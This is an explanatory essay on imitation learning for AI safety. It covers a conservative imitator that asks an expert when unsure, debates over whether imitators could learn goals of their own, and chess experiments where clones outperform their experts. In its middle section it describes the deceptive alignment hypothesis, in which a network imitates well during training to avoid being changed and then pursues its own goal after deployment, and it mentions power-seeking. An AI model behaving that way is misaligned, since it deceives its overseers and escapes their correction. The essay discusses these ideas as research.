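The imitator never swerves on its own, because one plausible model gives swerving zero probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never takes.

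If w is the probability the imitator initially gives the true model, that model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The imitator also asks less and less often. With |A| possible actions, the cubes of its probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\,(24/w + 12).$$

This total is finite, but with 10 actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, it is about 2 × 10³². The imitator could therefore query the expert at every step of any feasible run without exceeding the bound.

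It did far better in a toy example, in which the imitator learned a travel agent's restaurant choices for three clients from about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, most of which needed no recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times. No client left because of unsuitable choices.

The guarantee also requires that the models include the true demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person, and that the demonstrator remain available. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues recommend limiting how far a policy trained by reinforcement learning can diverge from an imitator of this kind, which would be at least as strict as limiting its divergence from the demonstrator. But such an imitator takes too much computation for large networks, and nobody yet knows how to approximate one efficiently. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the plausible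 models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss a model that matters.

### Whether a good imitator needs goals of its own

Log loss measures only a network's probabilities and doesn't measure how it computes them. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible network trained to copy human decisions should learn to approximate the process behind them, which includes planning. The approximation will not be exact, and a small difference could matter. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the network learns to plan without a limit and begins to seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger is very uncertain how serious this is, and notes that mistakes in copying may be harmless.

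Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner must fit all its data. Nobody has ever pursued a goal by first securing control of the world, so a model that predicted this behaviour would fit human data badly. An imitator may well need to simulate human planning, but that planning is limited and a bit lazy, and simulating a plan is different from carrying it out.

Cohen and Hutter also answer the *deceptive alignment* argument, which they trace to Hubinger and colleagues (2019). It says that a network might contain a component with its own goal, which imitates well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues that goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network must also contain a part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the component with the goal could only approve that prediction, which they say "a rock could do", so training should replace this component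 with something simpler or more useful.

These arguments about what training would favour come without experiments to test them. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger is strongest when the recordings include decisions on which limited and unlimited planning would differ. Without such decisions, both kinds of planning may fit the recordings equally well, and only the network's general tendencies determine which one it learns.

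Experiments show that imitators represent more than actions. The persona patterns in GPT-4o are one example. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports another, in which the internal activity of a network trained only to predict the text of chess games reflected which side was winning. Neither result shows that a network pursues a goal of its own.

### Exceeding the expert

If imitation limits a system to its expert's level, it limits both how dangerous and how useful the system can be. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that "even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the source", apart from gains in speed and consistency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise sees no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people it copies.

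A clone of many experts can outperform each of them. Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake, different for each player. A clone of all three learns to give the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. If the clone samples from these probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, like the players, but if it always takes the most probable move, it is right every time. If all three players favoured the same mistake, however, that mistake would have a probability of 0.6, and a clone that takes the most probable move would always make it.

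Zhang and colleagues prove both halves of this. With k experts, each equally likely to have supplied any recorded action, the ideal clone f̄ is their average, and so is its expected reward R:

$$R(\bar f) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

Ordinary sampling therefore cannot beat the best expert. Lowering the temperature makes sampling less random and turns the clone into something like a majority vote. At a low enough temperature, the clone beats every expert if and only if always taking the most probable action would. Chambers and Michie used the same principle in their pole-balancing program, which always made the trainer's more frequent push.

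The experts can also have different strengths. Suppose two players each play perfectly in half of all positions and pick at random among four moves in the other half, and each is perfect where the other guesses. Each is right 62.5% of the time. In every position, their average gives the best move a probability of 0.625 and each other move 0.125, so a clone that takes the most probable move is always right.

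To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. Each network was trained only on games between players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It received the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

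At a temperature close to zero, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

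The network trained only on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less varied data, since these players chose more similar moves in common positions. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The comparison covers only three networks, so it is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

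*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three routes to transcendence: removing errors, selecting among experts' skills, and generalising skills beyond what any single source showed.

Christiano suggests another way past the limit, which is to copy a person who works with AI assistants. The clone could then assist the next demonstrator, so ability could grow over several rounds. The premise that the expert behaves acceptably would have to hold for the assistants as well as the person.
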